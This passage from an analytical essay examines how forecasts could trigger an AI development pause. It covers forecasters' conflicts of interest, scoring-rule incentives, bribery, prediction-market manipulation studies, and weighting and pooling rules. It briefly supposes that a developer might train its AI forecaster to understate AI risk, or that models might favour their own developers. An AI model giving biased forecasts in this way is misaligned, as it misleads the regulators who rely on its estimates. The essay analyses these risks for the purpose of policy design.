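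The rules he wants would hurt some of his accusers. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, which sells AI chips, accused him of lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. Fortune also reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the same charge about Anthropic's warning of an AI-powered cyberattack and said the aim was to restrict open-source models.

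A company can profit from a true warning, so none of this settles whether Amodei's forecast is right. An act against his company's interests, such as slowing down while rivals carried on, would be better evidence of his sincerity than an essay.

### Forecasters who also propose policy

The AI Futures Project both makes forecasts and recommends what governments should do about them, though it has no AI model to sell. When it proposed limits on computing power and on the use of new models in AI research, it estimated their effects with its own forecasting model, using the median assumptions of two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. If the government adopted the group's risk cap and appointed the group as an assessor, the group would supply forecasts for a rule it had designed, and a high forecast would make its earlier warnings look wise.

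In the group's favour, it says whose assumptions it used and calls itself "highly uncertain" about how fast and how dangerous the transition will be. It also recommends that the government start with a simple pause or limits on computing power, neither of which requires risk forecasters. A group that mainly wanted power for forecasters would probably have recommended starting with the risk cap.

Such overlaps are common in a small field. Abaluck, who designed the trigger that relies on AI evaluators, is a co-author of Karger's survey. Karger is seeking money to design prediction markets. A grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made the survey possible, and the organization also funds a great deal of AI safety work. These connections don't make the survey wrong, and a rule that disqualified everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who study forecasting.

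### Why a link between job and forecast does not prove bias

People choose their jobs partly because of what they already believe. Imagine 100 people, half of whom put the risk of an AI disaster at 5% and half at 15%. Of the 50 calmer people, 20 go to work for developers and 5 for safety organisations. Of the 50 more worried people, 5 join developers and 20 join safety organisations. The average forecast is then

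(20 × 5% + 5 × 15%) / 25 = 7%

at the developers and 13% at the safety organisations. The gap is six points, yet nobody has lied or changed their mind.

Real surveys show gaps between groups' forecasts that fit this explanation and others. *Futures with Digital Minds (2025)* asked how likely it was that digital minds, meaning computers with conscious experiences, would exist by 2040. The median answer was 50.5% among researchers who study the subject, 35% among experts in philosophy, science and social science, and 31.5% among non-experts. The specialists may be biased, because their work would matter more if digital minds were coming soon. But people who already expected digital minds had more reason to study them, and the specialists may also know more.

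Forecasters' other beliefs about AI can also affect their forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group, found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected it later. A regulator who compared forecasts only by employer might mistake that difference in belief for a difference in interest.

Following the same people as they change jobs would be more informative. Sarma and colleagues describe a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute that questions the same experts repeatedly. If its members lowered their estimates of risk after joining developers, their earlier beliefs could not explain the change. They might still have learned something reassuring at work, rather than been swayed by their employer's interests.

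### What surveys show about different groups

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy staff, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The groups mostly agreed. Their median forecasts for annual US economic growth in the years to 2030 were all 2.4% or 2.5%. On average, economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The groups differed more when asked to assume rapid progress and look ahead to 2050, with the median economist forecasting growth of 3.5% and the median AI expert 5.3%.

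Forecasts differed much more within the groups than between them. Among AI experts, the middle half of estimates of the chance of slow progress ranged from about 17% to 60%. A regulator can therefore infer little about someone's forecast from their occupation.

This is weaker evidence against bias than it looks. For most results, Karger and colleagues combined industry staff with policy staff, who might have opposite interests in a pause, so their biases could cancel out. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed the survey. No government was going to act on the answers, so developers' employees had nothing to gain by biasing their answers.

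The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes superforecasters and a mixed group of experts, made up of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents estimated when AI would outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, if it did so this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The experts gave a lower chance of harm and a later date than the superforecasters, whereas exaggerating the importance of their own field would probably have led them to do the opposite.

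Hubinger is an exception. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5%. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone, in a much shorter time, at more than twice that, although he was working for a company that a pause could hurt.

The best comparison of accuracy comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the forecasts of the tournament's 169 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Subject experts and superforecasters did equally well overall. Working on a danger evidently didn't ruin the experts' judgment of events in the next few years, though these results are weak evidence of how well they judge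 disasters decades away.

### Whether AI forecasters have an interest

A developer that would lose from a pause could deliberately train its model to give low estimates of AI risk. It could also cause low estimates by accident, by training the model to be reassuring in general.

Governments could buy forecasts from companies that are not frontier developers. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) uses AI forecasts from three such companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. These companies have a commercial interest in persuading governments to rely on AI forecasters, and their systems may still run on a frontier developer's model. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) for combining superforecasters with AI.

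Using models from several developers may add less protection than it seems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved questions from Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean their errors rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlation between human forecasters was usually 0.1 to 0.3.

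If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation *r*, averaging them reduces error about as well as averaging this many independent forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

Spiro's method probably exaggerates the problem. He measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If three forecasters correctly give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads and it lands heads, all three are 50 points too low. Their errors match perfectly even though none made a mistake. A fair comparison would measure human errors the same way on the same questions. The models are also old, and newer ones may differ.

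The study did not test whether models favour their developers. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", which doesn't obviously help any of their developers. A regulator could look for favouritism by asking every model about every company. If Claude rated OpenAI as much more dangerous than the other models did, and Anthropic as much safer, the difference would stand out because the models usually agree. But all developers could lose from an industry-wide pause, and if all their models underestimated the risk for that reason, a regulator could mistake the shared bias for a consensus.

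### How widely to define an interested forecaster

Karger's survey had 159 forecasters, not counting the public. A definition of interested forecasters that covered only AI company staff would remove 27 of them. It would miss a policy researcher whose employer campaigns for a pause, or an economist who owns a lot of Nvidia shares.

A broad definition that covered anyone with a career or reputation in AI would also remove the 25 policy staff and the 24 economists who work on AI, leaving 45 other economists and the 38 superforecasters. These 83 people would have fewer conflicts of interest, but the panel would have lost nearly everyone who works on AI for a living.

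A broad definition of financial interest is no easier to apply, because many ordinary pension funds own AI shares. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that holds a tenth of its money in AI companies would lose $2,000 if those shares fell by a fifth. The employee with $1 million of shares would lose a hundred times as much. If forecasters had to disclose amounts, a regulator could tell these two people apart and decide whether to exclude the employee or give her forecast less weight. Disclosure of amounts would still miss the evaluator who owns no shares but hopes to work at Anthropic next year.

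## How far a stake can move a pooled forecast

If the twenty forecasters in the earlier example report honestly, their average is 9.1%, just below the 10% that starts a six-month pause. Suppose the government pays each of them $1,000 minus $1,000 times their Brier score, and can score and pay everyone even if the pause starts. Misreporting then costs a forecaster, on average, $1,000 times the square of the gap between her report and her belief.

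One forecaster who wants the pause can start it alone. The average has to rise by 0.9 points, so the twenty reports have to rise by 18 points in total. She can supply all 18 by reporting 32% when she believes 14%, at an expected cost of

$1,000 × 0.18² = $32.40.

If the four forecasters who gain from the pause share the work, each adds 4.5 points and loses about $2.

She may not know what the others will report. But even if she thinks adding her 18 points would raise the chance of a pause by only 5 percentage points, it is worth doing if she values the pause at more than $648.

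Larger payments help less the closer the average is to the threshold. To deter a forecaster who knows the other reports and would gain $100,000 from the pause, the government would have to raise the maximum payment from $1,000 to about $3.1 million. If the honest average were 9.9%, she would need to raise her report by only 2 points, and the maximum payment would have to be $250 million. If the honest average were 3%, she could not start the pause alone, because she would have to raise her report by 140 points.

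### When the action grows with the forecast

The incentive is easier to calculate if the action is gradual. Suppose the share of training that developers must give up rises linearly from 0% at an average forecast of 5% to 100% at an average forecast of 15%. Each extra percentage point in the average then adds a tenth of the full pause. The slope *L*, the change in the action divided by the change in the average, is 10.

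Take a forecaster who believes *q*, reports *r* and would gain *C* from the full pause. There are *n* forecasters, so her report moves the average by only 1/*n* of any change she makes to it, and moves the action by *L*/*n*. If *b* is the most she can earn for accuracy, she chooses *r* to maximise

*C*(*L*/*n*)*r* − *b*(*r* − *q*)².

The gain rises in a straight line as she exaggerates, while the penalty starts at zero and grows with the square. A little exaggeration is therefore always worthwhile. She stops when the next small increase would cost as much as it gains, which is at

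*r* − *q* = *CL*/(2*bn*).

With 20 forecasters, a slope of 10 and a $1,000 reward for accuracy, a stake of $1,000 raises her report by 25 points. If she would lose from the pause, *C* is negative and she understates the risk.

Limiting someone with a $100,000 stake to a shift of one point requires *b* to be $2.5 million. The maximum payout for the whole panel would then be $50 million, and the government would probably have to pay most of it, because an honest forecaster who believes the probability is 9% can expect to earn about 92% of the maximum. Each forecaster could earn more than a thousand times what Karger's survey paid.

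The shift in the average is the sum of everyone's shifts divided by *n*, and the action moves by *L* times that. If *B* = *bn* is the total budget for accuracy payments, the action moves by

*L*² × (total stakes) / (2*nB*).

The slope appears squared because a steeper slope makes people exaggerate more and also makes each exaggerated point matter more. A larger panel dilutes each person's influence, but this helps only if the newcomers have smaller stakes than the existing members. If everyone has the same stake, total stakes grow as fast as the panel, so enlarging it on a fixed budget adds no protection. Wüthrich and colleagues point out that enlarging a panel on a fixed budget also gives each member less reason to work hard on a forecast.

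### Why no payment formula solves the problem

A cleverer payment formula might seem likely to do better. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that it can't do much better. Their theorem covers every combination of a decision rule and a proper scoring rule with a limited budget, when the government does not know the forecasters' stakes. Unless the decision ignores the forecasts altogether, there will be some beliefs for which the manipulated action differs from the honest one. For small stakes, the difference is at least roughly

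(total stakes / budget) × sensitivity,

leaving out a constant. Sensitivity measures how much the action can change as forecasters alter their reports one after another. When the action depends on an average with a constant slope, sensitivity is about *L*²/*n*, so the theorem has almost the same form as the simple calculation above. No finite budget brings the difference to zero.

The result for a sharp threshold is worse. If the action jumps at the threshold, even the best possible rule can be wrong by at least a sixteenth of the jump, whatever the budget and however small the stakes. For a six-month pause, that is about eleven days. An ordinary average with a threshold can do much worse, since $32.40 was enough to shift the outcome by the full six months. But the theorem proves only that there are some forecaster beliefs for which the rule errs by at least that sixteenth, so a panel whose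 honest average is 1% may be quite safe.

The same paper gives a payment rule that comes close to the theoretical limit for many gradual actions. The rule penalises misreporting most heavily where a report has the most influence on the decision. With a single forecaster and an action that responds only between 5% and 15%, it penalises a small misreport in that range 5.5 times as heavily as it would if the same budget were spread evenly. This advantage mostly disappears in a panel of 20, because the other 19 reports could take any value, so almost any report might affect the decision. In the paper's example of a 20-person average, the rule reduces to an ordinary Brier-style payment.

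A government that knows the stakes can also pay forecasters to make up for what they lose from the decision, as Boutilier proposes. If the weather forecaster in his example gets $500 when the mayor hires her relative's banquet hall, the mayor can pay her $500 when the ceremony takes place in the park. She then has no reason to prefer the hall, and an ordinary scoring rule works again.

The government could promise the AI company employee who would lose $200,000 in a pause a payment of $200,000 if the pause starts. That is much cheaper than the $5 million in accuracy pay needed to hold her to a one-point shift, but the government has to know her stake precisely. If she would really lose only $150,000, she would gain $50,000 from the pause and have a reason to want it. Boutilier shows that a decision-maker who knows the stakes only roughly can limit misreporting but generally can't eliminate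 it. At the sharp threshold above, an error of $33 would be enough to make lying worthwhile. Voters might also object to compensating AI company staff for a pause.

### Why opposing interests may not cancel out

Some forecasters want a pause and others don't. In the formula for a gradual action, their exaggerations cancel if their gains and losses add up to zero, but there is no reason to expect that they will. The employee with $200,000 at stake might be on a panel with a policy researcher whose employer hopes for slightly more influence.

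Even equal stakes can fail to cancel when the probabilities are low, because nobody can report less than zero. The six forecasters who would lose from the pause each put the probability at 6%, so they can lower the total by only 36 percentage points, which lowers the average by 1.8 points. One forecaster who believes 14% can add 86 points to the total and raise the average by 4.3. If the six report zero, that one reports 100% and everyone else is honest, the average is 11.6% and the pause starts.

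Moderate exaggeration has the same problem. Under the gradual rule, with stakes of $1,000 each and $1,000 for accuracy, all ten interested forecasters want to shift their reports by 25 points. The four who gain can, and report 39%, but the six who lose can go down only to zero. The average rises from 9.1% to 12.3%, even though the losers have $6,000 at stake in total and the gainers only $4,000. This bias comes from averaging, and some other pooling rules give very low reports more influence.

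Exaggeration also destroys information. Suppose the six see an alarming test result at work and their honest estimate rises from 6% to 16%. Honest reports would raise the panel's average by three points, to 12.1%, and start the pause under the original rule. But people with these stakes would still report zero, so the average would not move. Even if the other side's exaggeration exactly cancelled theirs, the government would learn nothing from the test.

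### Bribes

Bribery is easier to prevent than bias from stakes that forecasters already have, because someone has to pay for a bribe. Wüthrich and colleagues show that a large enough budget for rewarding accuracy can make bribery unprofitable, in which case a rational briber gives up and everyone reports honestly.

In the paper's example, a city spends $30 million on flood barriers, plus $1 million for every percentage point of the experts' average forecast. A construction company makes a 5% profit on this spending and can offer the experts a share of the spending as a bribe. It has to pay that share even on the first $30 million, which the city would have spent anyway, but it earns extra profit only on the increase. If the experts are paid enough for accuracy, a bribe raises spending so little that the company loses money on it.

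| Number of experts | Accuracy budget that is enough to prevent bribery |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million |
| 20 | $5 million |
| 100 | $1 million |

With 20 experts and $5 million, someone who forecast a 90% chance of a severe flood would receive about $125,000 if it happened and $50,000 if it did not. These sums are large compared with the company's profit, which can't exceed $6.5 million. The budget needed to deter bribery grows in proportion to what the briber stands to gain, so a company with billions at stake in a pause would be very expensive to deter.

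The guarantee doesn't cover a typical AI pause trigger. It requires the action to change gradually and never fall to zero, but a pause is either on or off, and is usually off. A rival that promised forecasters a share of its gains from a pause would owe them nothing unless the pause started. With the sharp threshold and $1,000 accuracy payments, a $33 bribe to one forecaster would cover her expected penalty. Even for a gradual action, the guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that the briber pays a share of the whole action. A real company might instead offer a lump sum for changing the decision, and avoid paying for what would have happened anyway.

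There is also little practical evidence for the payment rule. Wüthrich and colleagues tested it in a simulation of lending, using data from 79 loans to farmers in Uganda, but the real loans did not use the rule. With ten advisers, the simulated lender made a little less than it would have by lending to everyone without advice. It made about twice as much with 1,000 advisers. When loan sizes responded less steeply to the advice, the lender did better than by lending to everyone, even with only ten advisers.

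### Traders with outside stakes

Traders in a prediction market can profit by correcting a false price, a defence that panels lack. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) notes that the dollar cost of moving a market price is also visible.

Some economists think manipulators can even improve a market. In the model in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009), other traders don't know exactly what price the manipulator wants. They allow for the push they expect, so it doesn't move the price on average. The manipulator's unpredictable trades are mistakes that informed traders can profit from, which gives people more reason to become informed. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post making the same argument, concludes that rich manipulators would be good for climate markets as long as almost anyone could trade.

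Chen, Gao and colleagues reach a less optimistic conclusion in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*. They imagine that health officials decide how much vaccine to buy using a market on how bad the next flu season will be. A vaccine maker, which gains from a high final price, trades first, and then one other trader responds.

If the second trader knows about the vaccine maker's interest, the price can still reflect what both of them know. A company with alarming data can push the price so high that a company with reassuring data would lose too much money by copying it, so the second trader can infer that the data is alarming. But the same market can also reach an outcome in which the company makes the same trade whatever its data shows, and the price then doesn't reflect that data. If the second trader isn't sure whether the company has a stake, and the possible stake is large, the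 price cannot reliably reveal everything the two traders know. An AI market with anonymous accounts seems closer to this last case, because nobody would know which traders worked for a developer or had bet against its shares.

Laboratory evidence is more reassuring. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which half the traders earned a bonus for higher prices. Those traders tried to raise prices, but the others offset this by accepting lower prices, and accuracy did not suffer. Everyone knew that manipulators were present, but not who they were.

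Real markets have done less well. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users traded with a virtual currency they could convert into charitable donations. Topics included elections, wars and the speed of AI progress. The researchers placed bets that raised the price by five points in a randomly chosen third of the markets and lowered it by five points in another third. They left the rest alone.

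The trades created a gap of about ten points between the raised and lowered markets. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The researchers left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move, and the average market had 27 traders.

Other traders corrected the price faster in some markets than in others. Prices recovered by 47% in a week where the same question also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23% elsewhere. They recovered by 33% in markets with more than the median number of traders, and by 17% in smaller ones. Rasooly and Rozzi predicted the direction of both differences, but the statistical evidence for them is fairly weak. They explain the incomplete recovery by suggesting that people treat the price as information, so a false price changes what they believe. In their simulations, traders who ignored the price undid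 about 40% of a push, while traders who trusted it completely undid none of it.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap shrank again, perhaps faster than before, but remained on all six days with complete data.

If a trigger fired as soon as a price reached 10%, a manipulator would only need to push the price there briefly. Averaging the price over a month would give other traders time to respond, but in the main experiment it would have removed less than a third of the distortion. A manipulator could also buy repeatedly, which the researchers did not do.

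Nobody has run such an experiment on markets with millions of dollars in them. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a push of a given size to last longer there, because other traders would need more money to undo it. Such a push would also cost far more than $15.72, but a company facing a pause might be able to afford it. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a rich trader with biased beliefs moved the price in proportion to their share of the market's money. The distortion lasted longer when other traders followed the crowd or learned slowly.

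Low probabilities create an imbalance in markets too. When "Yes" shares trade at about 9 cents, someone who wants to raise the forecast can buy them at that price, but someone who wants to lower it has to buy "No" shares at about 91 cents. Pushing the price down therefore takes roughly ten times as much money up front, even if the trader expects to get most of it back.

### How AI experts differ from the model

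The calculations above assume that forecasters understand the payment rule and respond to it exactly, but real people often don't. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a leading payment rule in *Belief Elicitation* by asking people to report probabilities they already knew. When participants had clear information about the incentives, error rates were above 40%, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. So the formula's 25-point shift is not a precise prediction of what an AI expert would do. Some experts would also refuse to lie for any amount of money, which the model does not allow for.

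The theorem assumes a proper scoring rule, but forecasting projects have not always used one. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives an example in which changing a forecast from 60% to 75% improved the score by 12% while making the forecast less accurate. Good Judgment had told the US intelligence research agency IARPA about this flaw during a forecasting programme, but other participants voted not to fix it. The theorem also assumes that the government can always see the outcome and pay accordingly. If a pause makes the forecasts impossible to score, a forecaster who exaggerates enough to trigger it may avoid the penalty.

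AI experts also care about their reputations, which can make them more honest. Rasooly and Rozzi quote a successful Manifold trader who called doing well there "somewhat of a badge of honour". An expert who feels that way stands to lose reputation as well as the accuracy payment from a bad forecast, which has the same effect as a larger *b*. Reputation works best as an incentive for questions that resolve soon, since a forecaster may have retired before anyone can judge a forecast about 2050.

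A reputation for consistency has a different effect, because it can weaken the influence of a stake while adding an error of its own. Suppose an expert once told a newspaper that the risk was 30%, now believes it is 10%, and dislikes contradicting her old statement as much as she dislikes losing accuracy pay. If she has no stake in the pause, the same kind of calculation gives a report of 20%, ten points above what she believes. A $1,000 stake would shift her report by 12.5 points instead of 25, because the penalty for exaggerating is now twice as large.

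An employer may also reward or punish an expert for the number she reports, whether or not it changes the decision. Adding more forecasters doesn't weaken this incentive, because she still fully controls her own report. The government could keep individual reports secret from employers, but that would also prevent the public from seeing who had exaggerated.

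## Excluding, down-weighting and capping interested forecasters

Accuracy payments would have to be enormous to outweigh a large stake, so a government might prefer to limit how much an interested forecaster can affect the result. It could leave her off the panel, give her forecast less weight, or cap how far any one forecast can move the average. Each option loses some of her knowledge, and how much that matters depends on how accurate interested forecasters are.

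### What exclusion costs

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between the forecasts of frontier laboratory employees and those of everyone else on resolved AI questions. The closest comparison is between AI experts in general and superforecasters, most of whom don't work on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group in its 2022 tournament assigned to four results that AI later achieved.

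| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought all four results unlikely, but the superforecasters were much further off. A trigger with a 20% threshold would have fired on the experts' average but not on the superforecasters'.

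But four questions is a small sample, and all four resolved in favour of fast progress, so a group that was merely optimistic about AI progress would also have done well on them. Across all 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while the median of everyone's forecasts beat a typical individual by about one standard deviation. On an average question, pooling many people's forecasts therefore helped far more than picking the right group.

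*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's standing panel, which had 76 industry members at its launch, 20 of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Forecasts in the first three surveys barely differed by occupation. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Removing the industry members would therefore have changed the panel's forecasts very little, at least while no government was acting on them.

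The panel's experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, though this was only five problems out of 15, so luck may have played some part.

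By spring 2026 the experts no longer had an advantage over the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. The experts expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic's staff had presumably seen what Mythos could do before most of the panel knew.

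Strong opinions about AI don't seem to ruin people's forecasts either. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, predicted its progress during 2025. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, so a broad definition of interest might exclude many of them. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On two questions about dangerous capabilities, they erred in the opposite direction from people exaggerating the danger. They predicted that AI would score 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, when the result was 82%, and they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

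Company leaders have larger stakes than almost anyone, yet their forecasts may have been the most accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) informally scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. A forecaster who assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd, who is on the institute's panel, judges that he also underestimated progress. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027, and it appears to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

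But these leaders made their predictions while raising money from investors, who like to hear that progress will be fast. If a high forecast could stop their companies' work, they would have a reason to make low ones. Their good record from before any trigger existed is therefore weak evidence of how honestly they would forecast under one.

Excluding insiders does the most harm when they know a fact that would change everybody's forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Experts and superforecasters thought AI would not reach particular capabilities that raise the risk until 2030. Within months, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity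 organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the virologists. A panel of those experts would have set off a trigger with a 1% threshold only if they knew about o3's result.

### The best weight for a biased insider

Instead of excluding insiders, a regulator could take a weighted average of two numbers, the insiders' forecast and the outsiders' forecast. Let *w* be the weight on the insiders. *V*ₒ is the variance of the outsiders' errors, *V*ᵢ is the variance of the insiders' errors, and *B* is the insiders' bias, the amount by which they are wrong in the same direction every time. If the two groups' errors are independent, the expected squared error of the weighted average is

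*w*²(*V*ᵢ + *B*²) + (1 − *w*)²*V*ₒ,

which is smallest when

*w* = *V*ₒ / (*V*ₒ + *V*ᵢ + *B*²).

Suppose outsiders typically miss by four percentage points, and insiders would typically miss by two if they were unbiased. If we count four points as one unit, *V*ₒ is 1 and *V*ᵢ is 0.25.

| Insiders' bias | Best weight on insiders | Expected squared error (outsiders alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 |
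| 4 points (*B* = 1) | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 8 points (*B* = 2) | 0.19 | 0.81 |

In this model, the best weight for insiders' forecasts is always above zero, so a regulator should never exclude insiders completely. Even when their bias is four times the size of their ordinary errors, including them improves the forecast a little.

To choose the right weight, the regulator has to know how large the bias is. If it assumes that insiders are unbiased and gives them a weight of 0.80 when their bias is eight points, the expected squared error is 2.76, almost three times the error from ignoring them. The opposite mistake, giving unbiased insiders a weight of only 0.19, produces an error of 0.66. That wastes a lot of good information but is still better than using outsiders alone. A regulator that is unsure should therefore probably give insiders too little weight rather than too much. If it knew the direction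 of the bias as well as the size, it could subtract the bias and go back to 0.80.

Insiders' and outsiders' errors are also unlikely to be independent, since experts and superforecasters have both tended to underestimate AI. If the correlation were 0.5, unbiased insiders should get all the weight, because outsiders would add nothing. Insiders with an eight-point bias should get a weight of 0.16. Changing the weights would not remove an error that both groups share.

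### Why a lower weight can backfire

The formula treats the insiders' bias as fixed, but insiders can change their forecasts in response to being given less weight.

Insiders at a struggling developer that would benefit from an industry-wide pause might want to raise the pooled forecast by 3.2 points. With a weight of 0.80, they have to overstate the risk by four points. The regulator eventually notices and applies the formula, which lowers their weight to 0.44, so they overstate the risk by 7.2 points instead. The regulator then cuts their weight to 0.22, and they overstate it by 14 points. At the next weight, 0.07, they would have to overstate it by 45 points. By then the regulator is almost ignoring the people who know most, and the pooled forecast is still 3.2 points too high.

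This doesn't always happen. If the insiders wanted to raise the forecast by only 1.6 points, the process would settle at a weight of 0.58.

The same problem arises in the panel of twenty, where one supporter of the pause could start it alone by reporting 32%, at an expected cost of $32.40. If the government halves her weight and shares the rest equally among the others, she has to report 55%, which costs her about $170, five times as much but still trivial compared with a stake of $100,000. To prevent her from starting the pause alone, the government would have to cut her weight from 5% to less than about 1.3%, which would nearly exclude her.

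Down-weighting works much better when the action grows gradually with the forecast. In the model that Wüthrich and colleagues use, a forecaster's gain is proportional to the size of the action, so she isn't aiming for any particular number. With her weight *w* in place of 1/*n*, the earlier formula for her exaggeration becomes

*CLw* / (2*b*).

Halving her weight now halves her exaggeration, because each exaggerated point hurts her as much as before but adds only half as much to the action. Her effect on the action falls to a quarter of what it was. So a lower weight can make someone exaggerate more or less, depending on whether she is trying to reach a threshold.

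### How the pooling rules compare

Some pooling rules limit exaggeration without anyone identifying the interested forecasters. Suppose in the panel of twenty, the six opponents of the pause all report 0%, the four supporters all report 99%, and the ten people with no stake still honestly report 9%.

| Pooling rule | Everyone honest | After exaggeration | Pause starts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.1% | 24.3% | Yes |
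| Trimmed mean, dropping two at each end | 8.9% | 18% | Yes |
| Trimmed mean, dropping four at each end | 8.5% | 7.5% | No |
| Mean, with reports capped at five points from the median | 9.1% | 8.5% | No |
| Median | 9% | 9% | No |
| Average of log-odds | 8.7% | 13.6% | Yes |
| The ten with no stake | 9% | 9% | No |

Dropping two forecasts at each end leaves in two supporters, whose forecasts of 99% are enough to double the average. Dropping four at each end removes all the supporters but leaves in two opponents, so the result is too low. To exclude everyone with a stake, the government would have to drop six at each end, ignoring 12 of its 20 forecasters.

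A cap keeps every report but moves extreme ones closer to the median. Here the government counts any report more than five points from the median as exactly five points away, so reports of 0% count as 4% and reports of 99% count as 14%. This cap happens to leave every honest report unchanged. In practice, a government would have to choose the cap's width before it knew how much honest forecasters would disagree.

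The log-odds method needs a minimum and maximum report, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity and a single report of 0% would pull the whole pool down to zero. The table therefore uses 0.1% and 99.9% for the extreme reports. If the opponents could report 0.001% instead, the pool would fall from 13.6% to 3.8%, so the choice of limits could decide whether the pause starts.

### When the median fails

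Using the median removes one reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't ensure that interested forecasters report what they believe. Lowering a forecast that is already below the median doesn't change the median, so the opponents who believe 6% gain nothing by saying zero. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that, when each person wants the result to be as close as possible to some ideal number, the median gives nobody a reason to misstate that number. But an interested forecaster's ideal number is often different from what she believes. If it is zero, Moulin's theorem implies only that she may as well report zero.

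That matters when her honest forecast would be on the other side. Suppose the forecasts of the ten people with no stake are more spread out, at 4%, 5%, 6%, 7%, 8%, 10%, 11%, 12%, 13% and 14%. The six opponents work for developers, and an alarming test result raises their honest estimate to 16%. If they report it, the median of all twenty forecasts is 14% and the pause starts. If they report zero, the median is 7.5% and development continues.

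The median can also fail when everyone is honest, because it limits the influence of a well-informed minority that has discovered something terrible as much as that of a minority that is lying. Suppose only four of the six developer employees in the original panel see the test, and it raises their estimates to 60%. The mean rises to 19.9%, but the median stays at 9%.

The median gives no protection once a majority of the panel is on one side. If eleven of twenty forecasters want a pause, they can set the median wherever they like. The choice of panel members therefore matters more than it would if the government excluded interested people from the start.

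### Earning influence through a track record

A government could ignore forecasters' interests and give more weight to those with better track records. It would then not have to decide whether a job offer or a pension fund counts as an interest.

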